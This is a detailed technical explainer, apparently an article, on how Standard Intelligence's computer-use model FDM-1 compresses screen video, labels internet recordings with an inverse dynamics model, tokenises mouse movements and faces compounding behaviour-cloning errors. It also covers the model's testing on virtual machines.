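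In video games, the method matched the full model's accuracy with 5.8 times fewer tokens, or about 38 per frame. When Aggarwal and Welleck also shrank the images to a quarter of their area, the method used 23 times fewer tokens than the full model, or about 10 per frame, and predicted clicks slightly less accurately. That is less than twice FDM-1's average number of tokens per frame.

Desktop programs were harder to compress. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop software, the router needed about 40% of the tokens (roughly 816 per screenshot) to match the full model. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that this is because desktop screenshots come after each action, while game frames are a thirtieth of a second apart and repeat much more of each other. An agent that took one such screenshot every five seconds would use about 163 tokens per second, almost exactly as many as FDM-1 uses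 for thirty frames. On desktop work, FDM-1's encoder may therefore capture continuous motion with as few tokens as other agents use for occasional screenshots, which is impressive if the text stays readable.

The same experiments support Standard Intelligence's point that screens need compression suited to their content. A simple rule that kept only regions whose pixels had changed scored 5.3 on OSWorld, compared with 18.1 for the trained router. The rule kept fewer tokens on desktop tasks, but it dropped unchanged text, which an agent often needs. A rule based on H.264, a common video format, scored 9.4. Both rules also gave the model a complete image at regular intervals, but this did not make up for what they dropped.

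Using fewer tokens doesn't reduce the cost by the same factor. In games, Aggarwal and Welleck's 5.8-fold saving in tokens made the model only 3.3 times cheaper to run and 2.9 times faster at processing its input, because the instructions and actions still took up space. FDM-1's encoder also has to process thirty frames per second before the action model can use them. Standard Intelligence has not published how much computing power that takes, so how much money or time its 50-fold saving in tokens saves is unknown.

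## How the recordings were labelled with keystrokes and mouse movements

Standard Intelligence's labelling network is an inverse dynamics model, which infers an action from what the screen showed before and after it.

A system's dynamics are the rules by which actions change its state. Given an empty document and a press of the K key, a forward model predicts a document containing a "k". An inverse model takes the two documents and infers that K was pressed.

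For a video with frames o₁ to o_T, an inverse dynamics model estimates

p(a_t | o₁, …, o_T),

the probability of each possible action a at time t, given every frame in the video, including the frames after t. A model that operates a computer has only the frames up to o_t, because the later ones don't exist yet when it acts.

### From simulated robots to Minecraft

Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, used inverse dynamics to teach simulated agents from demonstrations that lacked actions. Each agent first moved at random and recorded what its actions did. A network trained on this record learned to infer the action between two consecutive states. The network then inferred the missing actions in an expert's demonstrations, and the agent learned to copy those actions.

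The states were lists of numbers, such as positions and speeds, so the network did not have to interpret images. It needed 1,000 recorded steps for balancing a pole on a cart and 500,000 for making a four-legged "ant" run. The agents did about as well as agents trained with the expert's real actions, except at driving a car up a hill, where they did worse. Torabi and colleagues judged the method by these results and did not report how many of the inferred actions were correct.

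In one version of the method, the agent practised what it had learned, and the network retrained on the new record. In OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) pointed out that such a network can improve on a difficult situation only if the agent reaches it. They instead paid people to play Minecraft and logged their input.

Their labelling network trained on 1,962 hours of this play. On recordings held back from training, it predicted 90.6% of key presses correctly and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement (R²). It then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, from which a second network learned to play. After further training with rewards, the second network made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute attempts, compared with 12% for human players given the same goal.

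Baker and colleagues also found that inferring past actions took about a hundredth as much data as predicting a player's next action. They attribute this to the game's rules being far simpler than the range of things people do in it. Neel of Standard Intelligence gave the same reason for training FDM-1's labeller on a small share of the data. The company trained the labeller once and left it unchanged while it labelled the internet video.

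### From YouTube tutorials to general labellers

*VideoAgentTrek* applied the idea to ordinary computer use. One network finds when each action starts and ends and classifies it, for example as a click or a scroll. Another fills in details such as the position of the click or the text the person typed. GPT-5 then writes a short explanation of the step, based on the action, screenshots from before and after it, and what the presenter was saying.

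The system turned 39,000 YouTube tutorials into 1.52 million steps. Training an agent on these steps raised its success rate on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, from 9.3% to 15.8%.

The first network found 70% of the actions in recordings with logged input, and 88% of the actions it reported were real. It found 80% of scrolls but only 8% of single key presses, which it treated separately from typed text. Human reviewers checked the details of 500 actions from other videos and accepted 66%. If the 70% and 66% rates held for the same video, the system would label a little under half of all actions correctly.

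Standard Intelligence criticises *VideoAgentTrek* for reducing each step to a screenshot, an explanation and an action, because a model trained on that data never learns from the continuous movement that Blender requires.

Other labellers work from very short stretches of video. *Watch and Learn* (2025) infers each action from two consecutive screenshots. p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts*, an openly released model for macOS recordings, uses ten screenshots covering two seconds. On 44 clips that people had checked, it scored 0.86 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of reported actions that are real with the share of real actions that the model finds. The model inferred the direction of mouse movements almost perfectly but their length less accurately.

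A labeller can also do much worse on programs it has not trained on. *D2E* (2025) aimed to build one labeller for many games. The published model, open-world-agents' *Generalist-IDM-1B*, learned from 267 hours of play in 29 PC games. *Pixels to Keys* (Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues, 2026) reports that D2E's keyboard accuracy on two unfamiliar games was 63% and 28%.

| Labeller | Logged recordings used for training | Video available at once | Reported accuracy |
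|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | 1,962 hours of Minecraft | 6.4 seconds | 90.6% of key presses, mouse R² 0.97 |
| *VideoAgentTrek* | 154 hours of desktop use | 10 seconds | F1 0.78 for finding actions |
| p(doom) | macOS recordings | 2 seconds | F1 0.86, mouse R² 0.66 |
| Standard Intelligence | 40,000 hours of computer use | "minutes" | Not published |

The scores come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Standard Intelligence has not published the share of actions its labeller gets right.

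### Why a label can depend on later frames

On a Mac, pressing Cmd+C copies the selected text but changes nothing in the document. Someone who selects a sentence and pauses may be copying it or just reading it. If the same sentence appears all at once in another document ten seconds later, the person almost certainly copied it during the pause. Identifying the paste also depends on earlier frames, which show where the text came from. Standard Intelligence says its labeller can connect the copy and the paste because it considers minutes of video.

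This makes the end of a clip hard to label, because the clip lacks the later frames needed to identify the last few actions. Baker and colleagues processed 20-frame-per-second video in windows of 128 frames, moving the window forward 64 frames at a time. They kept only the labels for the middle 64 frames, so almost every label had at least 1.6 seconds of video on either side. That is long enough for most movements in Minecraft but far too short for many copy-and-paste sequences.

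Standard Intelligence has not disclosed the exact length of its window. However long it is, some people will copy something and paste it after the window ends.

### How the labeller fills in the actions

The company's labeller uses masked diffusion, which is related to the method many image generators use to turn random noise into a picture over a series of steps. A masked diffusion model starts with masks, placeholder tokens that hide the real ones, and replaces them over several rounds. The labeller learned to do this by predicting hidden actions in the contractor recordings. When it labels internet video, every action starts as a mask.

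Standard Intelligence describes the labelling as follows:

1. The labeller receives the frames in order, with masked action tokens between them.
2. For every mask, it calculates the log probability of each possible action. This is the logarithm of the probability, so a higher value still means a more likely action.
3. It selects the k predictions in which it is most confident and replaces those masks with the predicted actions.
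4. It calculates the remaining probabilities again, now using the actions it has filled in as well as the frames.
5. It repeats this until no masks are left, following a schedule of 16 steps.

In each round, the labeller therefore estimates

p(a_i | o₁, …, o_T, a_known)

for every position i that still has a mask, where a_known stands for the actions it has already filled in. If a clip had 1,600 positions and the labeller filled equal numbers each time, k would be 100. The company has not disclosed k or whether it changes between rounds.

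The labeller therefore predicts the easy actions first and can use them as evidence for the harder ones. The drawback is the extra computation, since each stretch of video may need 16 passes through at least part of the network. The company has not published how much computing power it used to label 11 million hours of video this way.

### A typed word, a copy and a paste

In a simplified example, someone types "cat", double-clicks the word to select it, copies it, clicks an empty line and pastes it. Each position holds one complete action, although real recordings have separate events for pressing and releasing a key.

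| Position | What the frames show | Correct label | When the labeller settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | "c", "a" and "t" appear one after another | C, A, T | Early |
| 4 | The word becomes highlighted | Double-click | Early |
| 5 to 7 | Nothing changes | Cmd+C once, otherwise no action | Late |
| 8 | The text cursor jumps to an empty line | Click | Early |
| 9 | "cat" appears all at once | Cmd+V | After the letters and clicks |

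The letters are easy to label because each one appears on the screen as the person types it. The paste is slightly harder because autocomplete can also make a whole word appear at once. But the word matches the one the person just selected, so a paste is much more likely.

Once the labeller has filled in the paste, that label is strong evidence that a copy came before it. The copy could belong at position 5, 6 or 7, with a one-third chance for each. "No action" therefore has a two-thirds chance at each position, which makes it the most confident prediction, and the labeller might fill it in at position 5. The copy then has a one-half chance of belonging at position 6 and the same chance at position 7. If the labeller fills in "no action" at position 6 as well, the copy must go at position 7.

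The person may have pressed Cmd+C slightly earlier, and nothing in the video can correct that. The sequence still makes sense because it has exactly one copy between the selection and the paste.

### Why independent predictions produce typos

A network that labels each position independently and picks the most likely label would choose "no action" at all three positions and leave out the copy. Choosing labels at random according to their probabilities would produce exactly one copy in only 44% of cases, none in 30% and more than one in 26%.

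Typing has the same problem, because programs take a moment to respond and the exact time of a key press is often uncertain. Suppose "hi" appears on the screen and two labellings fit the frames equally well:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier timing | H | I | No action |
| Later timing | No action | H | I |

Both labellings spell "hi", but at every position the two possible labels each have a probability of one half. If the network chooses each label separately, it can take H from the first row, H from the second and I from the second, which spells "hhi". Only two of the eight equally likely combinations spell "hi". The others spell "hhi", "hii", "hh", "ii", "h" and "i".

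If the labeller fills in H at position 1 first, the later timing no longer fits, so the next round gives I at position 2 and no action at position 3. Neel of Standard Intelligence was referring to this ambiguity when he said the company needed a generative approach because "there definitely are multiple correct IDM labels". A generative model learns which complete sequences are plausible and can output one of them.

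Baker and colleagues had a similar problem with the network that played Minecraft. Suppose half the players in a situation move forward and attack, while the other half move left and drop an item. A network that predicts each of the four buttons independently will press each one half the time, and will produce one of the two real combinations only one time in eight. They therefore made that network output combinations of buttons. Their labeller still predicted each button separately, which apparently worked well enough for Minecraft.

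Masked diffusion reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The labeller takes an action into account only in the rounds after it fills that action in. If it filled in positions 5, 6 and 7 of the copying example together, it would lose the copy just as an independent network does. More rounds make this less likely but take more computing power.

### The methods that did worse

Standard Intelligence settled on masked diffusion after trying several other methods. According to Neel, it began with a causal model, which uses only past frames, then moved to models that also use later frames. It trained these models with cross-entropy and with connectionist temporal classification (CTC).

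Cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classification, penalises a network by −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. Standard Intelligence reports that typos were "extremely common" when it used this loss at each position. Masked diffusion models normally train with a form of cross-entropy too, so the loss alone probably wasn't the cause. The more important difference is that a masked diffusion model also receives some of the other actions as input.

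CTC comes from speech recognition, where the order of the sounds is known but their exact timing often isn't. It trains a network to produce the right sequence by adding up the probabilities of all the timings that would give it. That seems well suited to uncertain key presses, but in its usual form CTC also predicts the output at each moment independently of the other outputs. It doesn't require precise timing either, and FDM-1 needs each action to be next to the right frame.

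A Hacker News reader suggested combining a model that uses only the past with one that uses only the future. Another member of Standard Intelligence replied that the team had considered combining CTC with a "reverse-causal mask", but that diffusion was simpler.

The company published no figures for these comparisons, or for its claim that its labeller overfitted much more slowly than causal models. When another reader asked for ablations (tests that change one part of a system at a time), Neel described the order of the experiments and the reasoning behind them. The explanation for the typos is convincing, but nobody outside the company can tell how large the improvement was, or whether the methods used equal amounts of data and computing power.

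### Shortcuts and keys that leave no trace

Neel acknowledged that shortcuts specific to one application are a problem for the labeller. In Blender, for example, pressing E pulls out the selected face. The video shows the face moving, but the labeller can infer that the user pressed E only if it has learned Blender's shortcuts. Some tutorial makers display their key presses in a corner of the screen, which would help. But users can change their shortcuts, and then even a labeller that knows the program well will be wrong.

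Differences between operating systems cause similar confusion. p(doom) warns that its model can mix up Cmd and Ctrl because it was trained only on recordings from Macs. If an action model learned from these mistakes to press Cmd+C on Windows, it would fail to copy anything.

Some actions are barely visible in any program. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) describes a screenshot as o = R(s), where s is the full state of the computer, including the clipboard and any unsaved changes, and R draws the visible part. Two different states can give almost the same image. For example, saving a file may change only one character in the title bar. Releasing a letter key normally changes nothing on screen, so a labeller has to estimate how long the person held it.

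*Desktop-Delta Bench* also tests whether leading vision-language models can identify an action from one image before it and one after. The best F1 score was 0.96 for clicks and 0.76 for drags. Human reviewers had removed examples in which the images did not clearly show which action had occurred, so actions in unfiltered recordings should be harder to identify.

### Common habits and rare keys

When the screen shows little evidence of an input, a labeller can still score well by predicting what people usually do. *Pixels to Keys* tested this with Trackmania, a racing game in which players press the accelerator about four times as often as either steering key. The weakest network had an F1 score of 0.90 for accelerating and 0.08 for braking. The best network had an overall accuracy of 93.8% but an F1 score of 0.69 for braking.

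Pillai and colleagues then compared their labellers with networks trained to play the game without access to later frames. A typical playing network scored about 0.8 for steering, and the best labeller 0.87. They suspect that the labeller had partly learned how people usually drive and was not relying entirely on the video. The training set contained only about 25 minutes of play, so this may be much less of a problem with 40,000 hours. Accuracy figures from Standard Intelligence for each key would still be useful, especially for rarely used shortcuts.

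One person may press Cmd+S after every paragraph while another relies on autosave. If their recordings look the same, a labeller can only assign both people the same average rate of Cmd+S presses.

### Edited and sped-up video

Online videos also contain changes that didn't come from the recorded computer's keyboard or mouse. If an editor zooms in to twice the normal size, a 100-pixel cursor movement looks like 200 pixels. If the editor cuts out the typing, a finished paragraph appears from one frame to the next. Speeding up the video can make a whole word appear at once.

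A masked diffusion labeller could make this kind of error worse. It might label the sudden paragraph as a paste with high confidence, then infer from that label an earlier copy that never happened. In the procedure Standard Intelligence describes, the labeller does not revisit actions it has already filled in.

Earlier projects removed much of this material before labelling. Baker and colleagues excluded videos with words such as "timelapse" in the title or description. They also trained a classifier on 8,800 hand-labelled images to find segments without logos, webcam pictures or other game modes. These filters and other selection rules cut about 270,000 hours of video to 70,000. *Pixels to Play* (2025) used a vision-language model to remove scenes that did not show gameplay.

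*VideoAgentTrek* ruled out desktop tutorials with frequent zooming or with overlays covering more than a tenth of the screen. It also kept only segments with a cursor visible most of the time, which reduced 10,000 hours to 7,377. Standard Intelligence's collection would need similar filters, but the company has not described any.

### Which errors the action model learns

The action model learns to assign the highest possible probability to the labeller's chosen actions. With enough data, its prediction approaches the average of the labels that follow similar frames and actions. A labelling error is therefore more likely to do lasting harm if it occurs regularly in similar situations.

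Suppose the labeller gets the K key right 96% of the time and otherwise picks a random neighbouring key. The action model will learn to give K a probability of about 96%. If it always chooses the most likely action, it will type K correctly every time, despite the errors in its training data. If it picks actions at random according to their probabilities, it will get about one K in 25 wrong.

If the labeller missed every Cmd+S, the action model would learn that people never save with that shortcut, and training on more video with the same missing labels would reinforce this error. Correct examples would have to come from another source, such as the contractor recordings.

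There is some evidence that a labeller doesn't need to be perfect. Baker and colleagues trained labellers on different amounts of logged play and used each to train a new Minecraft-playing model. These models got better at making items as the labeller's training data increased to about 100 hours, then improved little if at all. But labelling errors can matter more for typing, where one wrong letter can make a command fail, than for Minecraft, where holding a movement key slightly too long rarely affects the outcome. In Standard Intelligence's tests, models trained on inferred labels were slower to learn typing than models trained on contractor data, which the company attributes to labelling errors.

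## How the model predicts the next action

Once its videos had actions attached, Standard Intelligence could train FDM-1 itself, the model that operates the computer.

### What "forward dynamics" usually means

In control theory and robotics, a forward dynamics model takes the state of a system and an action, and predicts the next state:

s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)

FDM-1 predicts the user's next action, such as pressing E in Blender. It is therefore a policy, the term researchers use for a model that chooses actions, and it was trained by behaviour cloning. Its name suggests a forward dynamics model, which would instead predict how the picture changes after the user presses E.

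FDM-1 does not predict future frames, although AI Tools Atlas credits such prediction for the smooth mouse movements in the CAD demonstration. A model that predicts frames could simulate several actions and compare the results before choosing one, whereas FDM-1 can see what a click does only after making it.

*Forward Dynamics Models* (Ma, Jiang et al., October 2026) uses the same name and abbreviation for a family of robot-control models. The name suits these models better because, in training, they predict both an action and the images that should follow from it. When controlling a robot, they skip the images to save time, so they too act as policies.

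### The training objective

Standard Intelligence didn't publish a formula for FDM-1's training objective, but the usual one for such a model is

min_θ Σ_t −log π_θ(a_t | o₁, …, o_t, a₁, …, a_{t−1})

Here o₁ to o_t are the frames so far, a_t is the action that the labeller inferred at time t, and θ is the model's weights. π_θ is the probability that the model assigns to that action. The penalty is 0.11 if that probability was 90%, and 4.6 if it was 1%. Language models learn from text in the same way, except that they predict the next piece of text instead of the next action.

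The objective measures how well the model predicts people's actions, not whether those actions were sensible. If 70% of people in some situation click Save and 30% click Cancel, the model gets the lowest average penalty by predicting those shares, even if Cancel is the right choice.

Much of what the model has to predict is also trivial. Someone typing 60 words a minute presses about five keys a second, or ten events counting releases. At thirty frames per second, at least twenty frames each second contain no keyboard event, so a model that always predicted no event would be right on at least two-thirds of frames. A low average penalty is therefore weak evidence that a model can finish a task. In Minecraft, Baker and colleagues found that their model's penalty on the contractors' recordings began to rise after seven passes through the training data, but the model didn't get noticeably worse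 at the game.

### Frames and actions in one sequence

Neel of Standard Intelligence described the architecture as "a regular transformer with next-token predictions but with frames interleaved". A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, bases each prediction on all the earlier tokens in its context window. In FDM-1, those tokens alternate between video and actions, with the tokens for each frame followed by the action at that frame.

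While the model is running, the video encoder adds the newest frame to the sequence, and the transformer calculates a probability for every possible action. A program picks one action, sends it to the computer as a keyboard or mouse event, and adds it to the sequence. The next frame shows the result of that action.

The earlier actions are partly redundant, because the frames show their effects and a computer nearly always responds to the same input in the same way. The company used this redundancy in small experiments, hiding action events from the model to slow overfitting (memorising the training examples).

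FDM-1 isn't built on a language model, and it doesn't write out a chain of thought or call tools, the outside programs that many agents use to search the web or run code. It also doesn't use byte-pair encoding, which most language models use to group letters into tokens. To type "the", FDM-1 has to press and release three keys, whereas a language model can usually output the word as one token.

Standard Intelligence also trained FDM-1 on some or all of its 1.25 trillion transcript tokens, mainly to prepare the model for instruction tuning and to connect words with what happens on the screen. The full set is about a twelfth as much text as the company estimates Llama 405B was trained on. The company hasn't said how many of the tokens it used or where they go in the sequence, except that most actions have no transcript before them.

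FDM-1 doesn't write out its reasoning before it acts, which keeps the delay before each action short but leaves the people who oversee it with no reasoning to read. TBPN Digest reports that Standard Intelligence may still add text training or start a later model from a language model to improve reasoning.

### How key presses and mouse movements become tokens

Each key press, key release and scroll event has its own token. Separate tokens for pressing and releasing let the model hold Shift while it drags an object, or hold an arrow key throughout a bend in the road. Mouse buttons presumably have separate press and release tokens too.

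Mouse movement is harder because there are so many possible distances. On a full-HD screen, the cursor can move up to 1,919 pixels left or right and 1,079 up or down between two frames, which gives about 8.3 million combinations. To reduce these, Standard Intelligence splits the movement into horizontal and vertical parts and divides the first by the screen's width and the second by its height. It then puts each part into one of 49 bins, which are narrow for small movements and get exponentially wider for large ones. This leaves 2,401 combinations.

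The company hasn't published the bin edges. For illustration, suppose one bin is for no movement and 24 bins cover each direction. If the smallest of those 24 starts at one pixel and each edge is 37% further out than the one before, the last bin ends at almost the full width of a 1,920-pixel screen.

| Horizontal movement | Share of screen width | Illustrative bin | Movement the model can output |
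|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pixels | 0.16% | 2.6 to 3.5 pixels | 3 pixels |
| 600 pixels | 31.25% | 543 to 743 pixels | About 635 pixels |

The last column gives the middle of each bin on the exponential scale. The small movement is exact, while the large one overshoots by 35 pixels. This usually matters little because the model can correct it. The nearest movement back is about 37 pixels, which leaves the cursor 2 pixels short of the target, and a 2-pixel movement has its own bin. The correction takes two more frames, or a fifteenth of a second. People point similarly, with one fast movement and a few small adjustments.

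Dividing each mouse movement by the size of the screen lets recordings from different monitors share one set of tokens. The drawback is that the token for 3 pixels on one screen means 6 pixels on a screen twice as wide.

Baker and colleagues had used the same idea, with 11 bins each for horizontal and vertical movement. A Minecraft player needs fine movements to arrange items in a menu, but coarse ones are enough for walking and mining. In early experiments, making the bins finer for small movements improved the model's crafting.

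Bins also let a model represent a choice between two targets. Suppose half of users move 100 pixels left to one button, and the other half move 100 pixels right to another. A network trained to output a single number with minimal squared error will predict the average, which is no movement. If the network instead outputs a probability for each bin, it can assign one half to each movement. Predicting X and Y independently could still combine one target's X with the other's Y, just as predicting labels independently produces typos. Standard Intelligence hasn't said whether FDM-1 takes the chosen X into account when it predicts Y.

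### Why linear bins and polar coordinates did worse

Equal-sized bins have to be either very numerous or very wide. With 49 bins across the possible horizontal movements, each would cover about 78 pixels, and a 3-pixel movement would fall into the same bin as no movement. Giving each pixel its own bin would take 3,839 tokens for horizontal movement alone, and many of the tokens for large movements would appear very rarely in the training data. Neel said these linear bins were rejected because they create "too many tokens for the model to learn well".

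The team also tried polar coordinates, which describe a movement by its direction and distance. Neel said they seemed like a better solution but that the tokens "got too coarse too fast". He didn't elaborate, but the problem was probably that rounding the direction causes larger errors on longer movements. With 49 directions, neighbouring directions are about 7 degrees apart. If the cursor should go 600 pixels right and 20 pixels up, the angle is less than 2 degrees, so the nearest direction is straight to the right and the upward movement is lost. With separate bins for X and Y, the vertical part stays accurate to within a few pixels however far the cursor moves sideways.

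The company has not published results for any of these alternatives. Neel thought the team could do "way better" than its current bins, but said this had not been its main area of research.

### Predicting the next click

With every mouse movement token, FDM-1 also learns to predict where the next click will be. Suppose someone moves the cursor from the middle of the screen to a button in the corner over twenty frames. A model could predict most of these movements fairly well by continuing in the same direction at the same speed, without identifying the button. To predict the click, it has to work out from the first frame where the cursor is going.

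This extra training needs no additional labels, because the position of the next click is already in the recording. The model learns to predict this position but doesn't receive it as input, so it doesn't need it when it later operates a computer by itself.

Standard Intelligence says that this "helps produce accurate trajectories" but gives no comparison with a model trained without it. There is some indirect support from robotics, where Ma and colleagues extended a robot model, π0.5, so that it also learned to predict future images from its planned actions. Its average success rate on five real-robot tasks, such as packing a box and stacking cups, rose from 83% to 96%. A future image contains far more information than the position of a click, so the benefit for FDM-1 could be much smaller.

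One Hacker News reader wondered whether the model needed mouse movements, when it could instead predict where the next click would land and how many milliseconds later. That would probably be enough for buttons and menus. The reader acknowledged that CAD and video games need more, since the path of the mouse is part of the action there. Predicting the next click should also help less in those programs, because someone who orbits a 3D object to inspect it may not click again for several seconds, and that click may be unrelated to the movement.

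### How small errors can build up

A well-known weakness of behaviour cloning is that mistakes can compound. The model learns from situations that resulted from people's actions, but when it operates a computer, its own actions determine what it sees next. One wrong click can open a window that rarely appears at that point in the recordings. The model is then more likely to make another mistake, which can take it even further from what it saw in training.

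Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a model takes T steps and chooses a different action from the demonstrator with probability ε at each step, measured in situations from the demonstrations. The bound is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J(π) is the total cost of the model's attempt and J(π*) the total cost of the demonstrator's, where each step costs between 0 and 1. One factor of T comes from the fact that the model can make its first mistake at any of the T steps, and the other from the fact that this mistake can, at worst, spoil every later step. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the loss does grow this fast in some problems.

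FDM-1 takes 1,800 steps a minute if each frame counts as one. If it chose the wrong action once in 10,000 steps, the numbers would be as follows:

| Length of task | Steps | Expected mistakes if none led to another | Steps lost in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 300 | 0.03 | 9 |
| 1 minute | 1,800 | 0.18 | 324 |
| 5 minutes | 9,000 | 0.9 | 8,100 |
| 10 minutes | 18,000 | 1.8 | 18,000 |

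In the last row, the formula gives 32,400 lost steps, but a task can't lose more steps than it has. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) therefore writes the bound as the smaller of T and T²ε.

These figures exaggerate the danger for FDM-1. At 15 frames per second, the same task would have half as many steps and, for the same ε, a quarter of the worst-case loss, even though the task would be no easier. A model that acts more often makes more decisions, but most of them are as simple as continuing a movement. The bound also assumes that the model never recovers from a mistake, but a cursor that misses a button by ten pixels has usually done no harm.

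Later theoretical results are more favourable to behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed models that are trained with −log p, as FDM-1 apparently is, and use the same weights at every step. They showed that the chance of such a model departing from the demonstrator at least once during a task need not grow with the task's length. When it doesn't, the loss grows in proportion to T rather than T². In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, longer tasks did not increase the loss relative to the total reward available.

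That result depends on two conditions that FDM-1's training data doesn't meet. First, the demonstrator must always take the same action in the same situation, but the people in the recordings have different habits and aims. Foster and colleagues found that when demonstrators vary, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length. Second, the model must be able to represent the demonstrator's behaviour exactly, but people at a computer often act on things the screen doesn't show, such as a request from a colleague, and no model can infer all of those from video.

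The mouse bins add error even if the model always picks the right bin. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) proved that more training data does not remove this kind of error, and that it can grow as fast as the square of the number of steps. They proved this limit only for stable systems, in which the effects of a small deviation fade. A cursor isn't stable in this sense, because it stays wherever an inaccurate movement leaves it. FDM-1 can see the cursor and move it back, but any line it drew in the meantime will still be in the wrong place. However, Cao and Xie found fixed bins safer than codes learned by a network, which can turn nearly identical movements into quite different ones.

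### Whether recorded mistakes teach recovery

The standard remedy, which Ross and colleagues call DAgger, is to let the model act, ask an expert what they would have done in each situation it reached, and retrain the model with those answers added to its training data. Standard Intelligence can't do this with internet video because it has no way to ask the people in the recordings.

Pandey argues that the recordings already show people correcting their mistakes, which is a reasonable answer to part of the problem. The classic bound is so pessimistic because it assumes that the model has learned nothing about how to recover from a mistake, but millions of hours of video must contain a great many examples of people doing so.

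However, the recordings only cover mistakes that people make. FDM-1 might misread a digit in small text that its encoder has compressed too far, or press the same key again and again, which a person would rarely do. The company says FDM-1's training included no lag, so even a slow computer can put it in an unfamiliar situation. There may be few recordings that show how to recover from these problems.

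FDM-1 also has to detect when something has gone wrong. A misspelt word is easy to spot, but an invoice with the wrong amount looks like any other invoice. The person who typed it may notice because they know what the amount should be, whereas FDM-1 can detect the error only if the right amount appeared earlier in its context.

If someone types "teh", deletes it and types "the", the objective rewards the model for predicting the typo as well as the correction. Some actions, such as sending an email, are hard to correct afterward.

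Standard Intelligence has not reported how often FDM-1 recovers from its own mistakes. The CAD demonstration uses forking (copying the state of a virtual machine) to create checkpoints that allow repeated attempts from the same point, so it is poor evidence that the model can recover.

### How FDM-1 is given a task

A model that predicts what a person will do next has no built-in task, but the state of the screen acts as a kind of prompt by narrowing which actions are likely. On an empty desktop, a person might do almost anything, so the model spreads its prediction over many possible actions. Far fewer are likely when a half-finished gear is open in Blender.

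The few-shot prompt in the CAD demonstration narrows the prediction further, because after a few recorded examples of an operation, the most likely next step is to repeat it. For the gear, this meant pulling out one face after another. Neel said that the team used no fine-tuning data for Blender, and that with this prompt the model's base rates were "good enough" for repetitive work. At FDM-1's average rate, two minutes of demonstration would use about 20,000 video tokens, or 2% of a one-million-token context window.

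Demonstrating a task is a convenient way to show the model how to do it, but it doesn't work well for specifying what should change the next time. An engineer who has demonstrated a gear with 20 teeth and wants the next one to have 24 can tell a screenshot agent in a sentence. With FDM-1, they would need to find an example that implies the change.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the task no longer has to be in the context. For the driving demonstration, Neel drove for 45 minutes to collect about 81,000 frames. He steered with the arrow keys because FDM-1 had already learned to use them from its training videos, though a team member said this slowed data collection.

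The Minecraft experiments suggest how much fine-tuning can achieve. The model that Baker and colleagues trained on internet video initially made an average of 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for their contractors. After they fine-tuned it on about 420 hours of contractors building simple houses, it made 213 times as many crafting tables as before and made stone tools for the first time. Fine-tuning it instead on internet videos of the early game multiplied the number of crafting tables by only 2.5. The model therefore seems to have made so few at first largely because it was not directed at the task, and the recordings used for fine-tuning have to show the desired behaviour quite specifically.

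Instruction tuning would let people state a task in words. It normally means training a model on many written requests, each paired with a suitable response. For FDM-1, the response would be a recording of someone carrying out the request. Narrated tutorials are close to this, since the presenter often says what they are about to click. Baker and colleagues gave their model the captions of Minecraft videos and found that it became "weakly steerable".

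FDM-1 has far more transcripts to learn from, but the company's April 2026 funding update did not mention a version that follows instructions.

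## How it was tested and what it did

Standard Intelligence tested FDM-1 mainly on virtual machines, which are computers simulated by software on a server. During a real task, the model's actions change what appears on the screen, so recordings alone would not have been enough.

### Eighty thousand virtual machines

The test system handles more than a million rollouts per hour across 80,000 virtual machines. A rollout is one run of the model from a given starting state. Each machine runs a minimal Ubuntu Linux desktop with one virtual processor and 8 gigabytes of memory. A single H100, an Nvidia AI chip, can control 42 machines at once.

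Running all 80,000 at once would take about 1,900 H100s and 640 terabytes of memory, which is a lot of hardware for a company of six people. At thirty frames per second, each H100 would have to compute 1,260 actions per second. The post doesn't state how often the system ran at full size.

If every machine is busy, a million rollouts per hour comes to 12.5 per machine, so the average rollout takes less than five minutes, including any time spent resetting the machine. Five minutes of video uses about 50,000 tokens, or 5% of a million-token context window. Tests this short are poor evidence that FDM-1 can use nearly two hours of video, which the company presents as one of its main advances.

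### Why lag would harm the model

The system takes 11 milliseconds from capturing the screen to sending an action. A new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds, which leaves about 22 milliseconds for the program to respond and redraw the screen before the next capture.

Standard Intelligence worked to keep this delay short because FDM-1 was trained on screen recordings, in which the cursor moves almost as soon as the person moves the mouse. Suppose the cursor is 40 pixels to the left of a button, and FDM-1 moves it 40 pixels to the right. Without lag, the next frame shows the cursor on the button. If the picture is 100 milliseconds late, the next three frames still show the cursor 40 pixels away. A model that relied only on the picture would repeat the movement three times and end up 120 pixels past the button.

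FDM-1 also receives its own earlier actions, so in principle it could infer that the first movement had yet to take effect. But it had little opportunity to learn this from the recordings. Some menus must open late in videos of slow programs, though even there the cursor usually moves as soon as the hand does.

To shorten the delay, the company put the H100s and the virtual machines in the same cloud region, so data travelled a shorter distance. It also tuned VNC, the software that transmits the screen image, and wrote its own code for delivering mouse and keyboard input. Finally, it packed rollouts of different lengths end to end as input to the model. If three rollouts have 1,000, 4,000 and 10,000 tokens of context, packing them requires processing only 15,000 positions, compared with 30,000 if each is padded to 10,000.

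Packing speeds up the model's own computation, so the 11-millisecond delay presumably reflects that speedup. The company doesn't say whether it measured the delay with 42 machines sharing a chip or with fewer.

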